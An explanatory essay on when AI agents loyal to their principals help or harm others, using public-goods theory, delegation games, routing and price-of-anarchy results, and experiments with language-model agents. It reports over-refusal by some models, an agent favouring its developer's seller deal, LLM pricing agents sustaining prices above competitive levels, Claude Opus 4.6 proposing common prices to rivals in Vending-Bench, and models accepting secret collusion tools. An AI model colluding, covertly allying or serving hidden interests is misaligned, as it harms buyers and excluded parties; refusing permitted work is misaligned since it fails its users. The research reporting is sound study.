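# When AI agents loyal only to their own principals benefit everyone, and when they free-ride

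## What a loyal agent is, and how it can help or harm others

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone. It can search, buy, bargain or change computer settings, often without asking for approval at each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A loyal agent is an AI agent that pursues its principal's interests and gives no independent weight to anyone else's. Economists have long studied how people and firms that act this way affect everyone else, and most of their tools also apply to software.

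A freelance designer's agent might buy her a laptop, haggle over the price and later keep the machine patched against attack. Agents already do versions of all this. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents posted listings, made counteroffers and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking their owners for approval. Agents have been less reliable when shopping on the open market. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, as Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. An agent that picks the wrong television because it misunderstands its user is incompetent rather than disloyal.

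*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but takes the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. *Loyal Agents*, a project by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab with the magazine publisher and product tester Consumer Reports, aims to prevent such disloyalty, partly by drawing on the duty of loyalty that the law already imposes on company directors.

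Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly. A paper with the same main title, *Loyal Agents* (2026), defines loyalty as control over information. An agent bargaining for its principal should not reveal facts that weaken the principal's position. In single exchanges, training against adversaries cut the per-response rate of such leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models in conversations where a counterparty pushes back against the agent's principal. Some of the models refused far too often, and every remedy in the study reduced either leaks or excessive refusals but worsened the other. The perfectly loyal and competent agent is therefore an idealisation. It is useful because if such an agent harms others, better loyalty training will not fix the problem.

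### Spillovers, public goods and free riders

When the designer's agent haggles, the seller may get a worse deal. In parallel runs of Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Anthropic's larger model sold it and for $38 when its smallest model did. The $27 difference is a transfer between the two parties to the deal, whereas a spillover is a gain or loss that an action causes to people who had no part in the decision. Economists call spillovers externalities. *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a factory's pollution, which harms people who never buy from the factory, and a honey producer's bees, which pollinate the neighbours' trees.

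Like the bees, the security patch benefits others, because attackers use compromised machines to attack other machines. This is also why people underspend on security. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore recount an observation the economist Hal Varian made in 2000, when a typical virus used its host to bombard some company's website. A sensible consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on someone else. An agent loyal to her would reason the same way.

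Loyal service can also hurt outsiders. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little convenience, but other diners can't get a table. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that aligning an agent with one person does not account for its effects on third parties. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that individually aligned agents can behave badly as a group, but concedes that none of the studies it draws on established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experimental evidence is therefore weaker than the logical argument.

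Some spillovers reach everybody, including people who did not help pay for them. Economists call such a benefit a public good if it is impractical to exclude anyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. Streetlight meets both conditions. Fish in the sea meet only the first, because each catch reduces the stock, so economists class them as a common resource. Whether something is a public good can depend on the particular service and year, because technology changes who can be excluded. Radio broadcasts, for example, were a public good until digital transmission let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

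Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, she loses more by contributing than she gains from her own contribution, and her choice hardly affects theirs. The entry quotes David Hume, who observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. If everyone leaves the work to others, the meadow is never drained, and nobody free-rides because there is no public good to enjoy. Someone who checks a deployment of AI agents only for free riders may therefore miss this form of the free-rider problem.

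An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods illustrates the remaining terms. Bob and Sally would each value a local radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Whatever Bob does, Sally does better by keeping her money, and the same is true for Bob, so neither pays. That outcome is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the greatest total benefit to everyone counted. Here the total is 50 whenever the station is built, even if Bob pays for all of it, so building it is optimal regardless of who pays. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet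 all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

### One hundred firms and a security upgrade

Suppose 100 firms each have a loyal agent that decides, as in the patching example, whether to spend 3 units of money a month on a security upgrade. The upgrade is worth b to the firm that buys it and s to each of the other 99. A loyal agent compares b with 3, while someone who cares about all the firms compares b + 99s with 3.

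| b | s | Gain to the other 99 | Total benefit | Cost | What the loyal agent does | What is best for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 3 | buys | buy |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 3 | declines | buy |
| 2 | 0.005 | about 0.5 | about 2.5 | 3 | declines | decline |

When b = 4 and s = 0.1, the agent buys the upgrade to benefit its own firm, and the other firms gain 9.9 even though the agent didn't consider them. When b = 2 and s = 0.005, the agent is right to decline, because the upgrade costs more than it is worth to all the firms combined. So an agent that refuses to pay for something that helps others isn't necessarily free-riding. Loyalty conflicts with the common interest only when b = 2 and s = 0.1. The agent then turns down a total benefit of 11.9 because buying would leave its own firm with a net loss of 1.

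Suppose that those values hold for every firm, and that each upgrade adds the same benefit however many firms buy. If all 100 agents buy, each firm pays 3 and receives 2 from its own upgrade and 9.9 from the others', so it gains 8.9 a month. If one agent then drops out, its firm still receives the 9.9 and pays nothing, so it is better off by 1. The same calculation applies to every agent, so they all decline, and each firm forgoes the 8.9 a month. No agent has malfunctioned, and no principal has grounds to complain about its own agent.

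The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from published research. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) treats the security of connected systems as a public good, in which users invest too little overall because each user's investment also protects the others. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a rational buyer who follows the same rule as the loyal agent, spending up to the point where private benefit equals private cost and ignoring effects on others.

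Both works assume that s is positive, but it can be negative, because an attacker who finds one firm well defended may move on to its neighbour. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that when an attacker picks the most rewarding target, private defence becomes a contest over who gets attacked, and firms buy too much of it. In the running case, let b = 4 and s = −0.04. The buyer gains 4 and the other firms lose 3.96 in total, so the upgrade creates almost nothing and costs 3. A loyal agent still buys it, because 4 is more than 3. When all 100 firms buy, each ends up 2.96 a month worse off than if none had. Bono offers the argument as an extension of a formal model with one attacker and one defender, and has not derived an equilibrium for many defenders, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure it. Even so, the sign of s needs checking before its size. Bono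 also expects firms to underinvest in pooled information about attacks, which helps every contributor, so the same firm can spend too much on its own defence and too little on shared information.

### The linear public goods game

Economists study the clash between private and common interest with a standard game. There are n players, and each starts with e tokens. Player i puts gᵢ of them into a shared pool and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the pool by k and splits the result equally among all the players, whether they gave or not. Player i therefore ends up with

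payoff of i = e − gᵢ + (k/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

If player i contributes one more token, she gives up 1 and adds k to the pool, of which her share is k/n. Her payoff changes by k/n − 1, and the group's total payoff changes by k − 1. When k is above 1 but below n, her contribution therefore raises the group's total but lowers her own payoff. This is true however much the others give, so an agent loyal to her gives nothing. If every player has such an agent, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

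*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) notes that there is no dilemma outside that range. When k is below 1, the pool destroys value, so a loyal agent benefits everyone by contributing nothing. When k is above n, a contributor gets back more than she puts in, so a loyal agent contributes everything it has. These ranges correspond to the rows of the table above.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) sets the game for language-model agents with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 5. A token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group, which implies ten players. The payoffs for one round follow from the formula:

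| What the ten players do | A player who gives 20 | A player who gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 100 | – |
| Nine give 20, one gives nothing | 90 | 110 |
| One gives 20, nine give nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

Universal giving leaves everyone with five times as much as universal refusal, but in every mixed group the refuser is ahead. The instructions in that study also state that each agent will meet the same group for many rounds, so giving in one round could encourage others to give in later rounds, an effect the one-round formula leaves out. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses the same game and traces the zero-contribution result to economists' work of 1988. That result assumes rational players who care only about their own payoff, so experiments are needed to find out what actual models do.

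The game can mislead someone who applies it to a real deployment. In the game, a contributor gets the same return from her token as every other player, while a firm that buys security usually protects itself far more than it protects any other firm. At b = 2 and s = 0.1, each unit of money spent on security returns 0.67 to the buyer. In a game with 100 players and the same total benefit per unit, it would return 0.04. A modest subsidy could therefore lead the firm's agent to buy security, but it would not change what the player's agent does.

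Group size also has a different effect. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) finds that the problem worsens as the group grows, because a contributor captures only 1/n of an equally shared benefit. In the security case, the upgrade is still worth 2 to its buyer if the number of firms doubles. The agent still declines it, but the total benefit it turns down rises from 11.9 to 21.9. The same paper also considers cases where each extra contribution adds less value. There, self-interested players may give something, though less than the optimum, so a real deployment may well show too little contribution rather than the extreme case of none.

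### What to ask before a deployment

Nobody hands a judge the values of b, s and k. She has to work towards them, and then towards a remedy if one is needed, through these questions:

1. Whose gains and losses count, and would a loyal agent have its own reasons to cooperate?
2. How much of the benefit does the principal keep, compared with what it pays?
3. How do separate efforts combine: does the outcome depend on their sum, on the weakest or on the best?
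4. If the measure guards against something that spreads, how many must adopt it before the threat dies out?
5. Does the action change what others get through the number of users, through prices or through crowding?
6. Do simulated agents behave as the arithmetic predicts?
7. What have deployed agents done in comparable settings?
8. Where a gap remains, which rule, payment or bargain would close it?
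9. Should the agents themselves give weight to people other than their principals?

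## Decide whose benefit counts, and separate loyalty from cooperation

A shop's pricing agent affects at least three groups: the shop it works for, rival shops whose own agents react to its prices, and buyers, most of whom have no agent. Any deployment needs a list like this before anyone calculates gains and losses. Outsiders without agents are the easiest to forget, because many models of interacting agents leave them out.

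The judge also has to choose a measure of success. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total benefit, so one person's gain can make up for another's loss. A more cautious test is Pareto optimality, which an outcome meets if nobody could gain without somebody else losing, though a very unequal outcome can pass. A judge might instead look at how the worst-off person fares. Which outcomes count as best can depend on the measure, even with only two people and four possible outcomes.

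### Two loyal cars and one fast road

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose a route for a passenger. A car's payoff is 6 for taking the Autobahn and 2 for taking the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In the table, car 1's payoff comes first.

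| | Car 2 takes the Autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the Autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

In the original example, the passengers' payoffs may differ from the cars'. Suppose for now that they are the same, so both cars are loyal. If car 2 is on the Autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the Autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If car 2 is on the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the Autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The Autobahn is better either way, and the same holds for car 2, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had split up, one passenger would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4.

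The jam produces less total benefit than a split, 6 instead of 8. But in a split the passenger on the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3, so a judge who looks at the worst-off passenger would prefer the jam to every other outcome in the table. The disagreement disappears if the cars can take turns, because each passenger then averages 4, which is better than 3 by any of the measures.

Loyal cars may take turns without caring about each other's passengers. If the same two cars meet every day, each might weight tomorrow's payoff by δ relative to today's, where δ is between 0 and 1. A car due to take the beachfront can gain 1 today by taking the Autobahn instead, but the other car may then stop taking turns for good. Keeping the arrangement is worth (2 + 6δ)/(1 − δ²) and breaking it is worth 3/(1 − δ), so keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. Agents that meet often can therefore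 have selfish reasons to cooperate that don't exist when two cars meet only once.

### Four measures of delegation

The cars are playing a delegation game, in which each principal hands all choices to one agent and the agents then interact. The agents have one set of payoffs and the principals have another. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures for such games, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures | The two cars |
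|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's | 1, by assumption |
| Individual capability (IC) | How well an agent does for itself, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How closely the agents' preferences match the group's total payoff | about 0.35 |
| Collective capability (CC) | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close | 0 in the jam, 1 if they split up |

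A loyal agent has an IA of 1. IA is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and the principal's payoffs, after rescaling both to a common size. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. IC is 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of its attainable payoff range that the agent fails to get. The CA figure of 0.35 is calculated from the car payoffs, using the distance measure from the paper's experiments.

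The paper proves that the four measures are independent, meaning that any one of them can take any value while the other three stay fixed. A test showing that an agent is perfectly loyal therefore can't be used to predict how well it will get on with other agents.

The paper's Lemma 2 shows how bad the result can be. Let ŵ\* be the highest average payoff that the principals could get, and ŵ(σ) the average they do get in the equilibrium σ. Let ŵ₊ be the average if every principal could have her own best outcome at once, and ŵ₋ the average if every principal had her own worst. Then for any x above 0, however small, there is a game with two agents and two choices each in which both agents have IA = 1 and IC = 1, there is only one equilibrium, and

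(ŵ\* − ŵ(σ)) / (ŵ₊ − ŵ₋) = 1 − x.

Even when agents are perfectly loyal and competent, their principals can lose almost the whole difference between the ideal outcome and the worst one. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. With x = 0.02, payoffs that fit the proof are 0.99 each if both agents cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent gains 0.01 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each principal ends up 0.98 worse off than if both had cooperated.

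Agents with similar preferences can still reach bad outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a family of games, based on a puzzle called the traveller's dilemma, in which collective alignment approaches 1 but the agents lose nearly everything at the only equilibrium. In another of their games, the equilibrium is ideal, but agents that make small errors can settle on an outcome close to the worst. These results prove that such games exist, but don't show how often real deployments resemble them.

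Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss:

ŵ\* − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R(σ).

The first term is the loss from disloyalty. It grows with m̂ᵢ, which measures how much principal i's payoffs vary. The number of principals is n, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. Inside the square brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the loss from incompetence, the drop from the worst equilibrium between perfect agents to the worst one between agents that make errors. The other part is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor r\* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and R(σ) is a remainder that matters when the conversion rate differs from pair to pair. For the two cars in a jam, the disloyalty, incompetence and remainder terms are all zero, and the loss from failing to cooperate is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, which equals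 the passengers' average loss.

Because of the remainder, even perfect cooperation between loyal agents need not maximise the principals' total. Suppose the passenger in car 1 has a flight to catch, so each unit on her car's scale is worth 3 to her, while a unit on the other car's scale is worth 1 to its passenger. Her car is still perfectly loyal, because tripling every payoff doesn't change her preferences. Two cars that cooperate perfectly maximise their own total, which is 8 whichever of them gets the Autobahn. If car 1 gets it, the passengers get 18 and 2, a total of 20. If car 2 gets it, they get 6 each, a total of 12, which is the same total as in the jam (9 and 3).

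Proposition 3 states the general result. If IC and CC are both 1, the agents reach the highest total on their own scale. If IA is also 1, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals. If every agent's scale also has the same ratio to its principal's, the outcome gives the principals the highest total. An assistant told only to book the earliest slot can't convey that its user's appointment is urgent and another user's is routine. Bargaining with payments can reveal such differences.

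Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games and found that the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. In games with about ten outcomes, with the other measures held at 0.9, alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games. The theoretical limits grew looser in larger games, so Theorem 1 is probably more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong than for calculating a loss. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Capability was much harder to estimate, and their method requires observing the agents acting both alone and together, so a developer who tests one agent at a time can't estimate collective capability.

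### Where selfish choice has a limited cost

Lemma 2 rules out any general limit on the losses loyal agents can cause their principals, but some classes of games do have one. Researchers express this limit using the price of anarchy, which *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines as the ratio between the worst equilibrium outcome and the optimal outcome. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choice causes no loss.

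The best-known class is routing. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) studies networks in which every user takes the quickest path, given the congestion that the others cause. Suppose two roads join two towns. One always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the first. Every loyal navigation agent therefore picks the second road, and with all the drivers on it, the trip takes everyone an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would need 30 minutes and half 60, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

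*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) recounts the proven result that when each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, total travel time under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. This limit holds however many roads the network has, and a network of two roads is enough to reach it. Someone who knows only that delays are linear can therefore say in advance that selfish routing will add at most a third to total travel time.

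The ceiling depends on each driver being a negligible part of the traffic and on delays being linear. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives a ceiling of 5/2 for linear delays when each player is large enough to affect the delay alone. If the second road instead takes x⁴ hours, all the drivers still take it and spend an hour, but the best split would cut the average to about 28 minutes, a ratio of 2.15. The ceiling keeps rising as delays become more sensitive to traffic. Linear public goods games have no fixed ceiling either, because the ratio between universal giving and universal refusal equals the multiplier k.

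Agents in use may never reach an equilibrium, because they keep adjusting to each other. Roughgarden proved that, for most of the classes of games researchers had studied, the same ceiling also applies to agents that learn by minimising regret. Over time, such an agent does about as well as it would have done with the best single fixed choice. Language-model agents are not guaranteed to perform this well. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simple rule to the behaviour of one kind of language-model pricing agent, and the rule lacks this guarantee.

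The routing results also count only the drivers, so a price of anarchy close to 1 is no evidence that people who live beside the road and breathe the exhaust are better off.

### Cooperation that outsiders pay for

When the two cars cooperate, their passengers gain, and the example involves nobody else. When sellers are in equilibrium, they compete and prices stay low, but the best outcome for them as a group is a monopoly price. A rise in their agents' collective capability therefore hurts buyers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation between AI agents in an undesired manner, which is incomplete until someone decides whose wishes count.

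Economists first showed the effect with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns the value of each price by trial and error. Two such programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to, but only after long and costly training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the test with language models, which need no training in the market. In each of 300 rounds, two agents each set a price for their own firm. They saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profit, but not the demand formula, and they could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

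In a version run in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, between the single-round equilibrium price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit per firm was 27.19, compared with 22.29 in equilibrium and 33.75 under monopoly. The agents therefore closed about 43% of the profit gap between equilibrium and monopoly, which is the sellers' optimum. This corresponds to a collective capability of roughly 0.43.

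The experiment's demand formula also lets us calculate what buyers lose. The table assumes that both firms charge the same constant price. Buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

| Price at both firms | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (equilibrium) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.79 (GPT-5.2 average) | 65.0 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
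| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At a price of 1.79, the sellers gain about 20 a round and the buyers lose about 28. The difference of 8 is wasted because some people stop buying goods that are worth more to them than they cost to make. The actual sellers gained less than the table shows, about 10 between them, because their prices varied. This would look like successful cooperation if we counted only the sellers, but it is a loss overall once we include the buyers.

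Each agent is loyal to its firm and does what the firm asked, and the firms may all have acted in good faith. The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. In the original runs with GPT-4, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. As with the cars that take turns, a seller gives up a quick gain today because breaking the pattern would cost it more later.

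If that is right, collusion should weaken when one seller cares little about the future or can't see what its rival is doing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise long-term profit priced 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted agents priced at about that level. When one of each competed, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When one agent had less access to past market data, they were 7% above it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the result (21%), because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

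The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in a single run with a different set-up, Bichler and colleagues saw four agents hold the highest permitted price from round 74 onwards. So a market with several sellers is probably safer for buyers than a market with two, but a judge can't rely on the number of sellers alone.

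How much buyers gain also depends on what the agents can see. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of deploying language-model sellers in a market where two firms offer identical goods and buyers take the cheaper one. In one set-up, each agent saw the full record of prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. In the other, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept 15% of the total surplus when both firms used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second.

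Total surplus is the same in both cases, because in this market a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. Measuring success by total benefit would therefore show no difference between the two deployments. In a second market, where the goods differ and a high price drives some buyers away, the first set-up lost 12.9% of the surplus that competition would have produced, while a version of the second lost only 0.8%. However, hiding rivals' prices is not a reliable remedy. In one run with mixed agents, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it took 71% of the profit.

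Agents that can talk to each other don't need to signal through prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports a case from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run simulated businesses. The testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked.

The outsiders may also be principals with their own loyal agents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and told them this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but when the offer didn't mention unfairness, they accepted 49% to 100% of the time, depending on the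 model and the tool. In games between four smaller models, the allies pulled ahead and the other players fell behind. An agent that gives weight only to its own principal has no reason to refuse such an alliance unless it expects to be caught or face retaliation.

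## Work out how much of the benefit the principal keeps

A loyal agent acts when its principal's own gain covers the cost. Studies often report something slightly different: an action's total benefit, and the fraction of it that goes to whoever pays. That fraction is the private share. Dividing the agent's rule by the total benefit puts it in the same terms. The agent acts when

private share ≥ cost / total benefit.

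In the example of the 100 firms, the security upgrade costs 3. A firm that values the upgrade at 4 keeps 29% of the total benefit of 13.9. Its agent buys the upgrade, because keeping 22% would be enough to cover the cost. If a firm values the upgrade at 2, its agent declines, because the firm would keep only 17% of the total benefit of 11.9 and needs 25% to cover the cost.

An upgrade can fail the test even when the buyer keeps most of the benefit. In the variant where the neighbours gain almost nothing, the buyer keeps 80% of the benefit, but the required share is 120% because the upgrade costs more than its total benefit. An upgrade can also pass the test without being worth its cost to the group, because the private share exceeds 100% when the upgrade harms the neighbours.

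### Why a principal might pay without help

The public benefit is often a by-product of something the principal wants anyway. The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such cases as joint products, where one activity yields both a private and a public output. The upgrade worth 4 to its buyer is an example. Another is a bug report that an agent files to get its own principal's job running, if the repair then helps every other user of the software. A judge can ask what the principal would lose by leaving the measure to others. If only a firm's own upgrade protects its customer records, the firm can't get that part of the benefit from its neighbours' upgrades.

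One party may also gain enough from a shared good to pay for all of it. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group with at least one such member privileged. Bob and Sally were not a privileged group, because each valued the radio station at 100 and it cost 150. If Bob valued it at 160, he would build it himself and Sally would listen for free.

Ownership can have a similar effect on security. Suppose a parent company owns 12 of the 100 firms, and an upgrade costs 3 and is worth 2 to the firm that installs it and 0.1 to each other firm. Each upgrade at one of its firms is then worth 2 + 11 × 0.1 = 3.1 to the parent, so the parent's agent buys all 12. The parent gains 0.1 per firm it owns, while each of the 88 outside firms gets 1.2 for free. The outside firms still don't buy upgrades, and the parent won't buy for them because an upgrade at an outside firm is worth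 only 1.2 to it. A large party can therefore provide part of a public good and still leave most of it unprovided.

Finally, the principal may care about the public result. If a firm's owner values each unit gained by other firms at slightly more than a tenth of a unit of her own, the upgrade that was worth 2 to her becomes worth more than 3. Her agent then buys it out of loyalty to her, even if it doesn't care about the other firms itself. But the agent has to know that she cares about them, because an agent told only to cut costs would decline.

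### Why one party's gift displaces another's

A principal who cares only about the result is equally pleased when someone else pays for it. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, worked out what happens when several such people decide separately how much to give to a public good. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, sets out the two-party version. Party i has a budget yᵢ, keeps xᵢ for private use and gives gᵢ, so xᵢ + gᵢ = yᵢ. The two gifts add up to the public good, G = g₁ + g₂. Each party takes the other's gift as fixed and chooses its own to get the combination of xᵢ and G it likes best.

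Suppose two firms depend on the same free software library. Each has a loyal agent that divides a budget of 60 between the firm's own software and the library's upkeep, and each firm values the result at √(xᵢ × G). This formula makes an agent want equal amounts of the two. Agent 1 can count firm 2's gift as money that the library already has, so it has 60 + g₂ to allocate and wants half of that to go to the library. Its own gift is therefore

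g₁ = (60 + g₂)/2 − g₂ = 30 − g₂/2.

Whenever firm 2 gives 10 more, agent 1 gives 5 less. Agent 1 offsets only part of the increase because firm 2's gift makes firm 1 better off, and a better-off firm wants more of both goods. In equilibrium, each firm gives 20 and the library gets 40. If each gave 30, the library would get 60, and the value to each firm would rise from 40 to about 42.4.

Adding more donors hardly helps. With nine such firms, each gives 6 and the library gets 54, although they would all do best if each gave 30, for a total of 270.

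Moving money between donors may not help at all. If firm 1 loses 10 of its budget to firm 2, the gifts change from 20 each to 10 and 30. The library still gets 40, and each firm still keeps 40 for itself. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that this holds generally for small transfers among people who give. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) note in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* that a lump-sum tax on donors likewise crowds out private contributions one for one when the proceeds go to the public good. That result assumes that the parties know each other's incomes. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* finds that when incomes are private, displacement can be less or more than one for one.

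Larger transfers do change how much the library receives. If 30 moves from firm 1 to firm 2, firm 1 stops giving, firm 2 gives 45, and the library receives 5 more than before. The combined value to the two firms rises from 80 to 81.7, but firm 1's falls from 40 to 36.7. Concentrating money with one principal can therefore increase both funding for the shared good and the total benefit while making the poorer principal worse off.

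The order of moves matters too. Ley describes a version in which one party commits to a gift and the other then responds. In the library example, the first agent does best by committing to give nothing. The second then gives 30, so the library gets 30 instead of 40. The first agent's firm gains, and the value to the second firm falls from 40 to 30. An agent that can make a credible public commitment could leave more of the cost to others than one that decides at the same time as they do.

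The model predicts that hardly anyone gives in large groups. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, recount a proof that only the richest contribute once the number of potential donors is large. Suppose 100 firms with the same tastes as before have budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each firm keeps no more for itself than the library receives in total, and gives the library the rest. The library ends up with about 87, so only the 13 firms with budgets above that contribute. With 1,000 firms spread over the same range of budgets, only 44 contribute, or about 4%.

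Real charities have far more donors than the model predicts. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988), which contains that proof, takes the mismatch as evidence that people also give for reasons other than the result. For example, a principal may like to do her part. A loyal agent that knows only which result she wants has no such reason to give, so it might follow the model more closely than she would. If she wants to give her share whatever others do, she has to tell the agent.

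The model also assumes that gifts add up, which isn't true when the weakest or the best single effort decides the outcome. It covers only people who value the same public good. Joint products, which give the buyer a private benefit as well as a public one, weaken the displacement because a neighbour's spending can't replace the firm's private benefit.

### A hidden car tracker

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. After the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so a car with Lojack is no less likely to be stolen than one without it. But Lojack makes stealing cars riskier in general, which benefits every owner in the area.

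*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) estimates the size of this benefit. Ayres and Levitt obtained confidential market-share data from the company (Levitt, 1998, *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*). According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data covered 57 US cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could compare theft rates across places and years.

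A simple comparison would mislead because high theft rates also lead drivers to buy more trackers and regulators to act differently. Landsburg describes this in *Property Is Theft* (1997) as the main difficulty Ayres and Levitt had to resolve.

*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived. These are changes over time, so Lojack may not account for all of each fall. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. They found no appreciable change in other crimes, so thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary.

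These are large effects for a device that only about 2% of cars carried five years after it entered an area. According to the lecture slides, the reason may be that many stolen cars go to workshops that dismantle them for parts. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a workshop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a tracker. For a workshop that handles 100, the chance is 95%. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

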